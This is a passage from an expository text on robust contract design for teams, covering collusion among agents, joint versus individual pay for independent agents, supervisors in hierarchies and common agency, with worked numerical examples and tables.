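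Aligned pay already encourages agents to take unexpected chances to help each other, and acting together also makes them more willing to do so. Suppose agent 1 discovers that it can raise the value by 10 by spending 5 to help agent 2. If agent 1 acts alone with a 30 percent share, it would receive only 3 of the increase, so it would not help. A coalition with a combined share of 70 percent would receive 7, so agent 1 would help, and the principal would gain 3. Under a tournament, an agent acting alone would not help a rival even if helping cost nothing.

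### Groups within a team

In a large team, a few close colleagues may cooperate even if the whole team does not. Under a linear contract, this never lowers the guarantee. To see why, suppose two agents with shares α₁ and α₂ and costs c₁ and c₂ form a coalition. Before they merge, they reduce the virtual surplus by c₁/α₁ + c₂/α₂. Afterwards they reduce it by

(c₁ + c₂)/(α₁ + α₂) = c₁/(α₁ + α₂) + c₂/(α₁ + α₂).

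Each cost on the right is now divided by a larger share, so neither term can be bigger than before the merger. The virtual surplus of every known action profile therefore stays the same or rises. The merger does not change the fraction of the value that the principal keeps, so the guaranteed profit cannot fall. If resting is free, the partners' guaranteed surplus cannot fall either. The same argument applies to further mergers.

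Acting together can have a large effect on the guarantee. For example, ten agents might each have a cost of 1 and together produce 100. If they all act alone, they guarantee nothing. The table shows the best guarantees if they form equal groups.

| How the ten agents act | Guaranteed surplus for partners | Best total share from a principal | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
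| In five pairs | 50 | 71% | 8.6 |
| In two groups of five | 80 | 45% | 30.6 |
| All together | 90 | 32% | 46.8 |

Free-riding thus depends on the number of independent decision-makers, which can be far smaller than the number of agents if some always act as one, as copies of one AI model might. In the team whose true surplus is 90, forming pairs raises the guarantee from zero to more than half of that surplus. A principal who can arrange the work so that small groups share information and agree among themselves on what to do may gain more than one who only adjusts the shares.

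### Contests and bonuses under collusion

The argument about merging agents requires fixed shares. Without them, agents who act together may stop working, as a tournament shows. In the earlier example, two agents compete for a prize of 10, and working costs each of them 3. Their total pay is 10 whatever they produce, so a coalition would do no work. Each agent would then net 5 instead of 2, and the principal would pay the prize for no work. The agents need only a way to hold each other to the agreement, not hidden actions or sabotage.

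Some other misaligned contracts guarantee the principal nothing when the agents act alone but a positive payoff when they collude. Two examples are the leader's bonus, which paid 30 to one agent and 10 to the other if a project worth 100 succeeded, and the individual contract, which paid each agent 40 percent of its own output. Total pay under both contracts is always 40 percent of the value, so a coalition responds exactly as it would to a linear contract. Its members have a combined cost of 10, so the principal is guaranteed 0.6 × (100 − 10/0.4) = 45.

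Even so, the principal has no reason to use these contracts, because a linear contract does as well when the agents collude and much better when they don't. A linear contract that gives each agent a fixed 20 percent share also guarantees 45 if the agents act as one, and it guarantees 0.6 × (100 − 25 − 25) = 30 if they act separately.

The target bonus for Holmstrom's two partners also works better when they act as a coalition. Acting alone, the first partner prefers the hidden trick, which earns each partner a bonus of 35 one time in five. A coalition prefers honest work, which nets 10, because the trick would earn it only 70/5 = 14 in expectation, less than the 30 that the second partner's work costs.

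The target bonus gives the principal a reason to collude too. If both partners work, the principal keeps 10. If one of them shirks, output is only 40, neither partner gets a bonus and the principal keeps all 40. The principal could secretly pay one partner 10 to shirk. That partner would net 10 instead of 5, and the principal would end up with 30. The other partner would lose 30 in wasted effort, so a partner who expects the other to be bribed will not work. Eswaran and Kotwal raised this objection to Holmstrom's scheme in 1984. A principal who pays fixed shares has no reason to offer such a bribe, because the principal's own payoff falls whenever output does.

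Relative pay can also prevent collusion. In another of Glover's examples, headquarters rescues both divisions if it sees that both are about to fail. Working costs a manager 1 and raises the division's chance of success without a rescue from 60 to 80 percent. A manager whose division succeeds, with or without a rescue, gets 6.25. Each manager nets 4.25 if both work and 4.75 if both shirk, because shirking together makes a rescue more likely. A manager who works while the other shirks nets only 4.5, so both may settle on shirking. A bonus for succeeding while the other division fails removes the problem, since a rescued manager never earns it. Headquarters has to know a good deal about the divisions to choose this contract safely, and it might do better to find a way to commit itself not to intervene.

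### When side agreements help a principal who knows the technology

When the principal knows the technology, the main argument for letting agents collude is that it can reduce the risk they bear. Agents who dislike risk want extra pay for bearing it, and paying them for results exposes them to risk because results are only a rough guide to effort. If the agents can see each other's effort, they can write agreements about it, which the principal cannot do. Itoh explains that the principal can then get the same work from them while exposing them to less risk. If the agents see only what the principal sees, their agreements do not benefit the principal.

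To benefit from side agreements between the agents, the principal has to make each agent's pay depend on the other's results, even if neither affects the other's work. This rules out relative pay, which helps when the same luck affects everyone. If a weak market reduces both agents' sales, for example, comparing them removes the effect of the market. Itoh reports that Holmstrom and Milgrom found in 1990 that the principal gains from side agreements if the correlation between the random parts of the agents' results is below a certain level, and does better without them if it is higher. Itoh's *Coalitions, incentives, and risk sharing* (1993) shows in a more general model that, under suitable assumptions, the principal can get any given pair of efforts more cheaply when the agents choose their efforts jointly.

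These results compare collusion with an ordinary contract under which agents do not report on each other. Itoh acknowledges that if agents can see each other's effort but cannot collude, the principal could in theory do better still by asking them to report on each other. He sets this possibility aside, arguing that actions are often hard to specify precisely enough for a formal contract. Colleagues can more easily reach an informal understanding about them.

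Collusion is more dangerous when an agent's job is to supply information. Itoh describes a 1986 model by Tirole in which a supervisor reports on a worker. The two can gain by agreeing to manipulate the reports, so the principal would like to forbid side payments, or even ignore the reports and rely on rigid rules.

In their review, *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?*, Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024) conclude that either collective pay or relative evaluation can be best, depending on the organization. Dai and Toikka's work narrows the choice for a principal who knows little about the agents' options. Such a principal cannot estimate the correlation needed to apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's cut-off, and, as the examples show, fixed shares keep their guarantee whether or not the agents collude.

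### Agreements without side payments

Side payments may be hard to arrange. Glover quotes Tirole's observation that organizations routinely forbid them and that side contracts are harder to enforce than ordinary ones. Without side payments, an agent will join an agreement only if the agreement itself makes that agent better off.

This limits the damage that joint shirking can do. Suppose the two partners with shares of 3/7 and 4/7 consider free shortcuts together. The first partner accepts a fall in value of at most 21 and the second a fall of at most 28, so both agree only if the fall is at most 21, which leaves at least 79. When the partners cut their costs one at a time, the two falls add up to 49, so by this calculation they have less to fear from a joint decision to shirk than from separate ones.

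An agreement between the agents may not hold, even if it would benefit both. In the worst case for these partners, both take shortcuts although both would be better off working. In the version with a value of 53, they net 22.7 and 30.3 from the shortcuts and would net 33.9 and 41.1 from working. But if they agree to work, each can gain a little by switching to the shortcut while the other keeps working. For every pair of actions in this game, either one partner alone or the two together can gain by switching. A theory of robust contracts therefore cannot assume that the agents play an equilibrium that no group wants to leave, because such an equilibrium may not exist.

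### Cooperation through repeated work

Agents who expect to work together again can hold each other to an agreement without a court. Suppose two partners play the same game repeatedly, each see what the other did, and return to shortcuts for good once either takes one. A partner who takes a shortcut while the other works gains about 0.4 or 0.6 once, then loses about 11 in every later round. Honest work is therefore an equilibrium if each round has at least a 5 percent chance of being followed by another.

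This figure comes from one technology, and other technologies would require a higher chance. But repetition never removes the equilibrium in which the agents repeat their best one-round choices, so it cannot lower a guarantee that assumes the best equilibrium.

Repeated interaction can also help agents sustain an agreement to stay idle. In the tournament with a prize of 10, two agents who agree to rest net 5 each per round. One who breaks the agreement by working nets 7 once, but if both work from then on, each nets only 2 per round. Resting together is an equilibrium if the chance of another round is at least 40 percent. Glover describes a subtler form of collusion under relative pay, in which two managers take turns working so that each makes the other look good.

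Che and Yoo (2001), in *Optimal Incentives for Teams*, show how a principal can design pay to use the incentives that agents give each other over time. As Glover explains, joint pay can then be best even when the principal has separate measures of each agent's performance, because it gives colleagues a reason to watch each other and a way to punish shirking. Joint pay works less well if one agent's effort can replace another's. Unless the incentives are strong, the agents may then take turns working, as students sometimes do in group projects.

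The robust shares pay agents more than they need to cover their costs, which may affect how well they cooperate. In *Cooperation or Collusion?*, Ishihara and Muramoto (2019) find that such extra pay strengthens the sanctions colleagues can impose on each other, because each has more to lose if the relationship breaks down. Stronger sanctions can support either productive cooperation or unproductive collusion. Linear pay makes cooperation more likely than collusion, since the agents all lose money when the value falls, but they could still use the sanctions to enforce a joint reduction in effort like the one that produced 66.

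Studies of top executives' pay offer some evidence on how colleagues behave. Glover reports that Li (2012) fitted several models to executives' incentives and judged them by how consistent their estimates of risk aversion were. A model in which executives cooperate through repeated interaction did best, followed by one in which each acts alone. A model with explicit side contracts and freely transferable payoffs did worst. Bushman and co-authors (2012) also found results consistent with less free-riding in executive teams that have been together longer. Executives are an unusual group, but these findings fit informal cooperation among long-standing colleagues better than a perfect coalition. On this evidence, cutting the agents' total share from 70 percent to 50 would be risky for the principal in the example.

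## When the principal knows that the agents work independently

So far, the principal has had to allow for the possibility that any agent can help or harm any other. But sometimes a principal knows that the agents work independently, for example when salespeople each call their own customers and can do little to win or lose a colleague's sale. *Robust performance evaluation of independent agents* (Kambhampati, 2024) studies a principal who is sure that the agents are independent but does not know everything each one can do.

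In the model, the principal sees each agent's output separately and values the sum. An agent's action determines only that agent's cost and the probabilities of that agent's own output. Luck is separate too, so once the agents have chosen their actions, one agent's result carries no information about another's. Kambhampati sorts contracts with terms from Che and Yoo:

- Under independent performance evaluation, an agent's pay depends only on its own output.
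- Under joint performance evaluation, it also rises with the other agents' output.
- Under relative performance evaluation, it falls as the other agents' output rises.

Agents who work independently cannot sabotage each other, so the main argument against individual pay no longer applies. In the earlier example, each agent could produce 50 at a cost of 5 and kept 40 percent of its own output. That contract guaranteed the principal nothing because one agent might take the other's finished work. Without that risk, the principal has two separate one-agent problems, and Carroll's formula gives a guarantee of 0.6 × (50 − 5/0.4) = 22.5 from each agent.

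If the principal also knew every action available to the agents, individual pay would be best. According to *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (2026), under Holmstrom's informativeness principle a colleague's output is useful to the extent that it filters out shocks that affect everyone. Independent agents have no shared shocks, so one agent's pay should not depend on another's output. Kambhampati's first result, the "anti-informativeness principle", reverses this advice when the principal fears that the agents have actions she does not know about. Some contract that links the agents' pay then always guarantees her more than the best individual contract.

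### Paying less when both agents shirk

Kambhampati's main example has two agents with one task each. With its numbers multiplied by 100, a success is worth 100 to the principal and a failure is worth nothing. Working costs an agent 25 and always succeeds. Each agent may also be able to shirk at no cost, with a chance of success that the principal does not know.

The best individual contract pays 50 for a success, as in the one-agent example with the same numbers. In the worst case, an agent who shirks succeeds just over half the time, and both agents shirk.

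Now suppose each agent gets 50 only if both succeed. As long as one agent works, the other's expected pay is the same as before, so shirking is no more tempting. But if both shirk, they both succeed only about a quarter of the time, and the principal pays half as much. The table shows expected amounts per agent.

| | Value | Pay, individual contract | Profit, individual contract | Pay, joint contract | Profit, joint contract |
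|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Both shirk | 50 | 25 | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |

The principal gains because a colleague's failures lower the average rate of pay when both agents have found something easier to do. Nalebuff and Stiglitz argued in 1983 that piece rates are costly to adapt to changing circumstances. A joint contract adjusts the rate without renegotiation.

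This advantage can also hold when the principal attaches probabilities to the hidden action instead of looking only at the worst case, which Kambhampati considers in the January 2024 version of the paper. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that both agents have a free action that succeeds half the time. The best individual contract pays 25 for a success, just enough to make the agents work when they have no such action. If each agent is paid 25 only when both succeed, they make the same choices, but expected pay falls from 12.5 to 6.25 per agent when they have the free action. If the free action is very likely to exist and almost as productive as work, the principal does best to pay nothing, so linking the agents' pay has no advantage.

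### The free-riding that joint pay creates

The example allows each agent only one hidden action. Suppose each also has a half-hearted action that costs 12.5 and succeeds just over 75 percent of the time. While the colleague works, a success earns 50 on average, so an agent will give up 25 percentage points of success to save 12.5. Once the colleague succeeds only 75 percent of the time, a success earns 37.5 on average, and the agent will give up another 33 points to save the remaining 12.5. Both agents then succeed about 42 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. With enough small steps of this kind, the chance of success can fall arbitrarily close to zero, so the joint contract that pays 50 guarantees nothing. Individual pay avoids this problem because a success earns 50 whatever the colleague does.

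The principal can limit the slide by paying more. Kambhampati finds that the best contract that treats both agents alike pays each 66.7 if both succeed and nothing otherwise. It guarantees the principal 33.3 per agent, compared with 25 under individual pay.

The lower bound on total pay from the proof for linear contracts gives a quick check. Total pay is 133.3 if both agents work, and each agent always gets half. Subtracting each agent's cost divided by its share leaves 133.3 − 50 − 50 = 33.3, so some equilibrium pays the agents at least 33.3 in total in expectation. They must then both succeed at least 25 percent of the time. Because their successes are independent, their expected output together is at least 100. It is exactly 100 when each succeeds half the time, and the principal then keeps 66.7, or 33.3 per agent. The principal also keeps 33.3 per agent if both always succeed, and at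 least that much in the cases between these two.

This protection is expensive if the agents turn out to have no hidden actions, because individual pay would then have earned the principal 50 per agent. The principal can avoid that cost with a weaker link, paying 50 for a joint success and 30 for succeeding alone. The profit is then still 50 per agent when both work, and the guarantee is about 26.7. This seems a better choice than the contract with the highest guarantee for a principal who thinks hidden actions are possible but unlikely.

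### Why relative pay brings no gain

Relative pay adjusts the wage bill in the wrong direction. Suppose a success earns 40 if the colleague also succeeds and 60 if the colleague fails. Each agent again has a free action that succeeds just over half the time. When the colleague shirks, a success earns 50 on average, so shirking is slightly better than working. When the colleague works, a success earns only 40, so shirking is better by a larger margin. Both agents therefore shirk, and the principal earns 25 from each, the same as with a flat payment of 50 per success.

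The same comparison works for other relative contracts that pay nothing for failure. The principal can replace such a contract with an individual one that always pays, for each success, the average amount a success earns when both agents shirk in this way. The individual contract guarantees the principal at least as much. A colleague's shirking makes honest work more rewarding under relative pay, but it also raises what the principal pays for each success. Kambhampati's proof covers two agents with the same actions who either succeed or fail, and the argument applies to schemes such as awards for the salesperson of the year.

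### What each result assumes

The first result uses contracts that pay each agent a share of its own output and raise that share with the average output of the others:

pay of agent i = (φᵢ + βᵢ × average output of the others) × yᵢ.

Here yᵢ is the agent's own output, φᵢ is a base share and βᵢ sets the size of the bonus. Both are positive.

In the example, the principal could pay an agent 40 for a success and 20 more if the colleague also succeeds. An agent who expects the colleague to fail gets 40 for a success, so it will not take an action that succeeds less than 1 − 25/40 = 37.5 percent of the time. Knowing this, each agent expects a success to earn at least 40 + 0.375 × 20 = 47.5, and so rejects any action that succeeds less than 47.4 percent of the time. Repeating the argument raises the minimum to 50 percent. At that rate, a success earns the agent 50 on average, and the principal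 gets 25 per agent.

The principal is therefore guaranteed 25, the same as under individual pay, if the agents are rational, know that the others are rational, and so on. If they play the equilibrium that is best for the principal, the guarantee is about 26.9. The contract also guarantees more than individual pay if the agents avoid any outcome when another would be better for all of them. If the principal expects the worst equilibrium, the contract guarantees only as much as individual pay.

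The second result is more specific about the best contract but covers fewer cases. Every best contract pays nothing for failure and pays more for succeeding together than for succeeding alone.

| | First result | Second result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Any number above one | Two |
| Output of each agent | Any range that starts at zero | Success or failure |
| Available actions | May differ between agents | The same for both, including hidden ones |
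| Contracts | Some joint contract beats every individual one | Compares all contracts that treat both agents alike |
| Behaviour | Rational play, with a strict gain unless the principal expects the worst equilibrium | The equilibrium that is best for the principal |

Both results assume independent outputs, risk-neutral agents and limited liability. Each agent must have a known action that produces more than it costs, and every known action must cost something. If a productive action were free, the best individual contract might pay nothing.

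The main results of the earlier versions assume that the agents are identical, with the same known and hidden actions. The January 2024 version lets hidden actions differ between agents only in a case with one known action and at most one hidden action per agent. In that case, a joint contract still beats the best individual one. Its general theorem for any number of agents assumes that the agents are identical and play the equilibrium that is best for the principal. The published paper drops both assumptions for its first result but keeps them for its second.

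The assumption that the agents share the same actions matters if the principal can pay them unequally, because nature must then choose one set of hidden actions for two different contracts, as in the coin toss between two shares. In the example, individual wages of about 32 and 54 guarantee roughly 61 in total, compared with 50 for equal wages. The joint bonus guarantees more, at 66.7. But Kambhampati finds that if working costs 75 instead of 25, unequal individual wages can beat the best joint contract that treats the agents alike.

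### Fixed shares and joint bonuses compared

The best contract in the second result is never linear in the team's value. As *Robust Performance Evaluation* (Kambhampati, 2021) explains, under a fixed share of the team's total, an agent who fails still gets money when the colleague succeeds. If the agent cannot affect the colleague's success, that money does not change what the agent does, so the principal can stop paying it and lose nothing.

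The next table shows the principal's total profit from the two agents in the example with a cost of 25, calculated with the formulas for both kinds of team.

| Pay for each agent | Profit if nothing is hidden | Guarantee if the agents are independent | Guarantee if they may affect each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 for its own success | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 35 percent of the team's total | 60 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
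| 66.7 if both succeed | 66.7 | 66.7 | 16.7 |

Fixed shares are close to the best choice when agents may affect each other, but they guarantee only about a third as much as individual pay when agents are independent. The argument for fixed shares depends on the possibility that one agent will gain by damaging another's result. A joint bonus is still justified without that possibility, because it reduces what the principal pays when both agents do badly.

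The joint bonus also does well in the last column because it aligns the agents' pay. Its guarantee is lower there than for independent agents because hidden actions might make the two tasks succeed or fail together. The agents would still both succeed at least 25 percent of the time, but they might produce nothing otherwise, which would make their expected output 50 instead of 100.

A principal who is unsure whether the agents work independently might therefore prefer the joint bonus in this example. That conclusion depends on honest work always succeeding. If it succeeds only 90 percent of the time, the best joint bonus guarantees about 7 when agents may affect each other, while the best fixed shares guarantee about 12.

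Kambhampati calls independent agents "co-actors" and the agents in Dai and Toikka's model a "real team". Both papers conclude that an agent's pay should rise with its colleagues' success, although Dai and Toikka allow every kind of interaction between agents and Kambhampati allows none. In many workplaces, colleagues can affect each other's results a little. Neither paper identifies the best contract for a principal who knows how limited that influence is.

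### Joint pay for salespeople who work alone

Kambhampati's main evidence comes from a 2003 study by Rees, Zax and Herries of 3,795 salespeople at a telephone company. The salespeople took calls individually, yet 3,287 had contracts that rewarded both their own sales and their group's. The formula gave 70 percent weight to an increasing function of individual revenue and 30 percent to an increasing function of group revenue, with both revenues measured against targets.

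A manager may know that the staff can follow the company's script but not know what easier, less effective tactics they might discover. Joint pay would protect the company if such tactics spread. But Rees and colleagues could not rule out peer pressure as a reason co-workers' sales moved together, and a company might use joint pay to encourage that pressure. The formula also matches the two-agent theory only if the group bonus starts when both agents have succeeded. Otherwise, people who sell nothing would earn a bonus from their colleagues' sales. Kambhampati leaves open whether the company's exact formula is optimal.

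Kambhampati suggests a similar reason for investors to use banks. A bank can make an employee's pay for managing one project depend on how a colleague's project turns out, so its wage bill falls if both manage badly. An investor who funds two separate entrepreneurs has no such link between their rewards.

### Other limits on what the principal fears

Kambhampati's results show that the case for pay that is linear in the joint result does not extend to principals who can rule out interaction between the agents. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) omits this exception when it sums up robust contracting for teams as favouring such pay.

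Other recent papers limit different parts of the uncertainty. Zuo finds that teams make no effort unless their pay is affine. This does not rule out a joint bonus here, because Kambhampati's agents, unlike Zuo's, know all the probabilities.

Even with one agent, the best contract depends on what the principal can rule out. Rosenthal (2025), in *Simple Incentives and Diverse Beliefs*, studies a principal who does not know what the agent believes about how output arises. If both know how effort affects average output, the best contract can pay nothing up to a threshold and a constant rate above it. Rosenthal also finds broad conditions under which the best contract pays a fixed amount plus a constant rate, with or without that shared knowledge.

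## Paying through a lead agent, and agents with several payers

So far the principal has paid every agent directly. But a government office that orders a bridge pays a contractor, who decides how to pay the builders, and an AI agent may hand parts of a task to other agents. The principal then has to worry about the terms set further down the chain as well as about hidden actions. An agent can also have several payers, as when investors pay the same manager to look after their separate projects.

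### A counterparty of any kind

Walton and Carroll cover many such arrangements by leaving open how the other side is organised. The principal offers a counterparty a contract w, which pays w(y) for output y. The counterparty may be a single worker, a firm or a team. Φ(w) is the set of output distributions that the principal thinks might result. It leaves out any distribution that the counterparty could produce but would not choose under that contract. The guarantee of w is the principal's worst case over Φ(w).

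Their main result needs two properties, in which E_F stands for the average under a distribution F.

- Richness means that if F is in Φ(w), and F′ has the same expected output and pays at least as much, so that E_F′[w(y)] ≥ E_F[w(y)], then F′ is in Φ(w) too. For any level of output, the principal has to fear that the counterparty will find the way of producing it that collects the most pay.
- Responsiveness compares w with a new contract w′. Suppose that E_G[w′(y)] ≥ E_G[w(y)] for every G in Φ(w), while E_F[w′(y)] ≤ E_F[w(y)] for some F outside Φ(w). Then F is outside Φ(w′) as well. The counterparty does not switch to something it used to pass over when that option pays no better than before and the others pay no worse.

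If both properties hold, then for any given contract, some linear contract guarantees at least as much. One of Walton and Carroll's applications, a team that splits its pay equally, shows how the proof works. In an earlier example, two such agents received a total of 30 when output was 50 and a total of 50 when output was 100, and their expected total pay could not fall below a floor of 33. Walton and Carroll's version assumes that every known action has at least a tiny cost and that the agents play the equilibrium that is best for them as a group. Φ(w) then contains exactly the distributions that pay the team more than its floor in expectation.

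In the worst case, these agents produce 57.5 and receive 33, or about 57 percent. Suppose the principal instead offers them that share of whatever they produce. No distribution in Φ(w) paid them a larger fraction, so the share pays at least as much for all of them. Under the original contract, producing 50 for certain paid 30, and the agents passed it over. The share pays only 28.7 for it, so by Responsiveness they still pass it over. Every distribution with an average output of 50 pays the same on average under a share, so by Richness the agents pass over all of those too. The same reasoning rules out every other average below 57.5. The principal therefore still keeps at least 24.5. The guarantee actually rises to about 29.4.

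The supporting line led to a better contract for this team, with a guarantee of 36. But that proof relied on a detailed account of how the agents choose their actions, while this proof uses only the two properties.

Neither Responsiveness nor Richness is enough alone. When a principal knows everything one agent can do, the counterparty satisfies Responsiveness but not Richness, which is why a bonus could beat a share in the table of three known actions. Walton and Carroll also prove a converse. They separate what the counterparty makes from what it is worth to the principal, as when a supplier can deliver several goods, and they strengthen Richness accordingly. If Responsiveness fails between two contracts, there are values for the goods that make a nonlinear contract strictly better than every linear one. The converse does not cover failures involving contracts that the principal could always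 improve by scaling all the payments up or down.

### Supervisors who know more than the principal

In the simplest hierarchy, the principal pays a supervisor, who offers a contract to a worker. Both payments depend only on output, and neither can be negative. The supervisor produces nothing, and the principal cannot contract with the worker directly. The principal knows only some of the actions the worker can take, and the results depend on what the supervisor knows.

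Suppose first that the supervisor knows everything the worker can do. She compares options by what they pay her minus what she has to pay the worker, so she responds to the principal's contract much as a single agent would, and Responsiveness holds. Richness holds because the worker may have a free action that pays the supervisor more than her current choice, and she could get the worker to take it without paying anything. The principal's best contract is therefore linear.

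The principal's best contract is also linear if the supervisor, who may know more than the principal, suspects that the worker has actions she doesn't know about and so chooses the contract with the best guarantee for herself. Because she does not maximize an expected value, it is less obvious that Responsiveness holds. Walton and Carroll show that any result she might bring about could also arise when she already knows that the worker would produce it for nothing. In those cases, she makes the same choices as someone who maximizes expected pay.

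The next table applies their formulas to the worker from the first one-agent example, whose known action has an expected output of 100 and a cost of 25.

| Whom the principal pays | Best share to offer | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|
| The worker | 50% | 25 |
| A supervisor who knows all the worker's actions | 57% | 9.7 |
| A supervisor who may know only some of them | 63% | 5.1 |

In the last row, the supervisor gets 63 percent of output and can guarantee herself (√63 − √25)², or about 8.6, by passing on part of her pay. If she knows the worker has a free action that pays her that much, she will accept that action and pay the worker nothing. Output is then 13.7, and the principal keeps 37 percent of it. In general, for expected output E and cost c, the best share to give the supervisor is the cube root of c/E, and the principal's guarantee is (∛E − ∛c)³.

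A supervisor could help because she knows more about the worker than the principal does, but she takes a margin and must leave the worker some pay above cost. Walton and Carroll call this problem the double marginalization of rents in *When are Robust Contracts Linear?* (2019), an earlier version of the paper. They find that it outweighs the benefit of better information. For any known technology, paying the worker directly guarantees the principal at least as much as using a fully informed supervisor, which guarantees at least as much as using a partly informed one. All three guarantees are equal if the most productive known action is free.

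The result extends to a supervisor with two workers, one who makes an intermediate good, such as parts, and one who turns it into the final output. The supervisor knows all their actions but can base pay only on the final output, and she can steer the workers to the equilibrium she prefers. Walton and Carroll prove that the principal should again give the supervisor a fixed share, but they do not show that the supervisor should pay the workers that way.

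### Why a supervisor and a worker are not one agent

The supervisor and the worker cannot be treated as one agent whose cost for each action is what the supervisor must pay to get it. An example from Walton and Carroll, with different numbers in the same proportions, shows why. A worker can produce 100 at a cost of 20, or produce nothing at no cost, and the principal pays the supervisor half of the output. The supervisor can get the work done for 20, so the combined agent would net 50 − 20 = 30. It would accept a costless alternative only if that produced at least 60.

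Now suppose the worker also has a free action that produces 100 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. To get honest work, the supervisor has to promise 33.3 for an output of 100, because the worker would prefer the free action for any less. That would leave her with 16.7. If she pays nothing, the worker will take the free action, and she receives 20 on average. She therefore pays nothing, output falls to 40 on average, and the principal keeps 20. With a single agent, the principal would have kept at least 30.

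The hidden action made the known action more expensive, from 20 to 33.3, because the supervisor sees only the output. This cannot happen when one agent both bears the cost and chooses the action. If the supervisor could see what the worker did and pay for it, the two would form a coalition with side payments, and the one-agent guarantee would apply.

More hidden actions can lower expected output further. In this example, one free action can lower it to about 37, and a continuous range of further actions can lower it to about 25. The costs of these further actions rise at a rate that makes the supervisor's gain from any increase in output only just cover the extra she would have to pay the worker, so she has no reason to ask for more than the minimum. Such a finely graded set of actions seems implausible, but even the single free action brings output well below 60.

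### A supervisor who knows no more than the principal

The case for linear contracts can fail if the principal is sure that the supervisor knows only the actions the principal knows. In Walton and Carroll's example, the worker has two known productive actions and can also do nothing at no cost. The table compares a two-thirds share of output with a bonus paid only for the higher output.

| Worker's known action | Cost to the worker | Output | Supervisor's pay under the share | Supervisor's pay under the bonus |
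|---|---|---|---|---|
| High effort | 50 | 105 | 70 | 70 |
| Low effort | 32 | 75 | 50 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The supervisor also fears hidden actions, so she bases the worker's contract on the known action with the largest gap between the square root of her pay and the square root of the cost. Under the two-thirds share, that is low effort, with a gap of 1.41 compared with 1.30. She passes on 80 percent of her pay, so the worker is sure of at least 8, which is 40 in pay minus 32 in cost. The worker will choose a hidden free action only if it also pays at least 8, so it must pay the supervisor at least 10 and produce at least 15. The principal keeps a third of that, or 5, and no linear contract guarantees more.

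Under the bonus, low effort brings the supervisor nothing, so she bases the contract on high effort and passes on about 85 percent of the bonus. The worker is then sure of about 9.2. A hidden free action has to produce 105 at least 15.5 percent of the time to match this, and the principal keeps 35 each time, so the principal's guarantee is about 5.4. With a fixed share, the principal would have to offer the supervisor more than 79 percent to get her to choose high effort, which would leave the principal too little.

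Responsiveness fails in this example. The share pays at least as much as the bonus for every result, and the two pay the same for any mixture of 0 and 105. Yet the worker is willing to take a free action that produces 105 in 15 percent of cases under the share, but not under the bonus. The share's payment for an output of 75 leads the supervisor to offer the worker weaker incentives.

The gain from the nonlinear contract is modest, about 8 percent here. In an example from Walton and Carroll's earlier version, the guarantee rises from 0.93 to 1.13, a gain of about a fifth. In both examples, the principal has to be certain about what the supervisor knows. If the supervisor might know of another action that sometimes produces 105 and otherwise nothing, she could choose it, and refusing to pay for 75 would not prevent that.

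A supervisor's ignorance can also help the principal. For the worker with an expected output of 100 and a cost of 25, a share of about 53 percent guarantees 14.7 if the supervisor knows only what the principal knows. That is well above the 9.7 and 5.1 in the earlier table, because the supervisor cannot settle for a mediocre free action she has never heard of, so she keeps paying the worker a share. But the best guarantee falls to 5.1 if she might know even one action that the principal does not.

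These comparisons rest on stronger assumptions than the one-agent result. Walton and Carroll acknowledge that limited liability is less natural between firms than between a firm and a person. The comparisons also assume that a supervisor who is not fully informed chooses by her own worst case, which makes the worst-case criterion a prediction of her behaviour as well as a way for the principal to judge contracts. This second assumption is not needed when the supervisor is fully informed.

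Richness may also be too strong for some counterparties. Walton and Carroll consider a counterparty that can make its results riskier without changing their average, but cannot rearrange them in other ways. If Responsiveness holds, the principal needs to consider only concave contracts, under which each additional unit of output pays no more than the one before. Such a contract gives the counterparty no reason to add risk. Fixed shares are concave, but another concave contract may do better in this case.

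### One agent with several principals

*Robust Contracts in Common Agency* (Marku, Ocampo and Tondji, 2022) studies two investors who own separate projects and pay the same manager to run both. Economists call this common agency. Each investor knows some of the actions the manager can take and can base payment on the output of both projects. Limited liability applies only to the manager's total pay, so one investor can take money from the manager if the other's payment covers it.

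Whatever one investor offers, the other has a best reply that ties its own profit to the manager's total pay by a straight line. If both investors use such contracts, everybody's payoff depends on the combined output of the two projects. Let y₁ and y₂ be the two outputs, and let θ₁ and θ₂ be the shares of combined output that the investors keep. The first investor's contract is then

w₁ = (1 − θ₁)y₁ − θ₁y₂ − k,

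and the second investor's is the same with the subscripts exchanged and k added instead of subtracted. The constant k is a transfer from one investor to the other that passes through the manager. Marku and colleagues prove that there is always an equilibrium of this form in which both investors keep a positive share.

Suppose both investors know that the manager has an action that produces 100 from the two projects together at a cost of 25. In the symmetric equilibrium, each investor pays the manager about 71 percent of its own project's output and collects from the manager about 29 percent of the other's. The manager keeps 42 percent of each project's output, so it gains nothing by favouring one over the other.

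If the investors acted together, they would offer 50 percent, as a single principal would. The next table shows the same calculation for more investors, with the same total output and cost.

| Number of investors | Manager's share | Guaranteed output | Guaranteed profit of all investors | Manager's payoff from the known action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, or several acting together | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
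| 2 | 42% | 40.7 | 23.5 | 17.2 |
| 5 | 34% | 27.5 | 18.0 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 31% | 18.4 | 12.8 | 5.7 |

This is free-riding among the payers. An investor who takes a slightly larger share leaves the manager with a smaller one, which lowers the output that everyone can count on. The investor gets all of the extra share but bears only part of the loss. With two investors, the manager bears most of the loss, with a payoff that drops by nearly 8 while the investors together lose 1.5. With ten, the investors' own guarantee is about half of what it could be. Marku and colleagues prove that when two investors know the same actions, competition never produces a higher surplus than acting together.

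The same problem appears when the payers know the average result of every action but not how results vary. Zuo shows that for any set of contracts, some set of affine contracts guarantees every payer at least as much. But the agent's effort falls as the number of payers grows. If the cost of effort is proportional to its square and the total benefit of each unit of effort is fixed, Zuo's formula gives half the efficient effort with one payer, a third with two and an eleventh with ten.

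### When no payer can take money from the agent

The result for two investors depends on each being able to take money from the other through the manager. If neither contract can charge the manager, perhaps because the projects are in different countries, an investor who wants a share of the other project's output has to pay the manager a fixed fee large enough to cover the most that share could cost. Marku and colleagues find that this reverses the comparison, so competition between the investors leads to a higher surplus than acting together.

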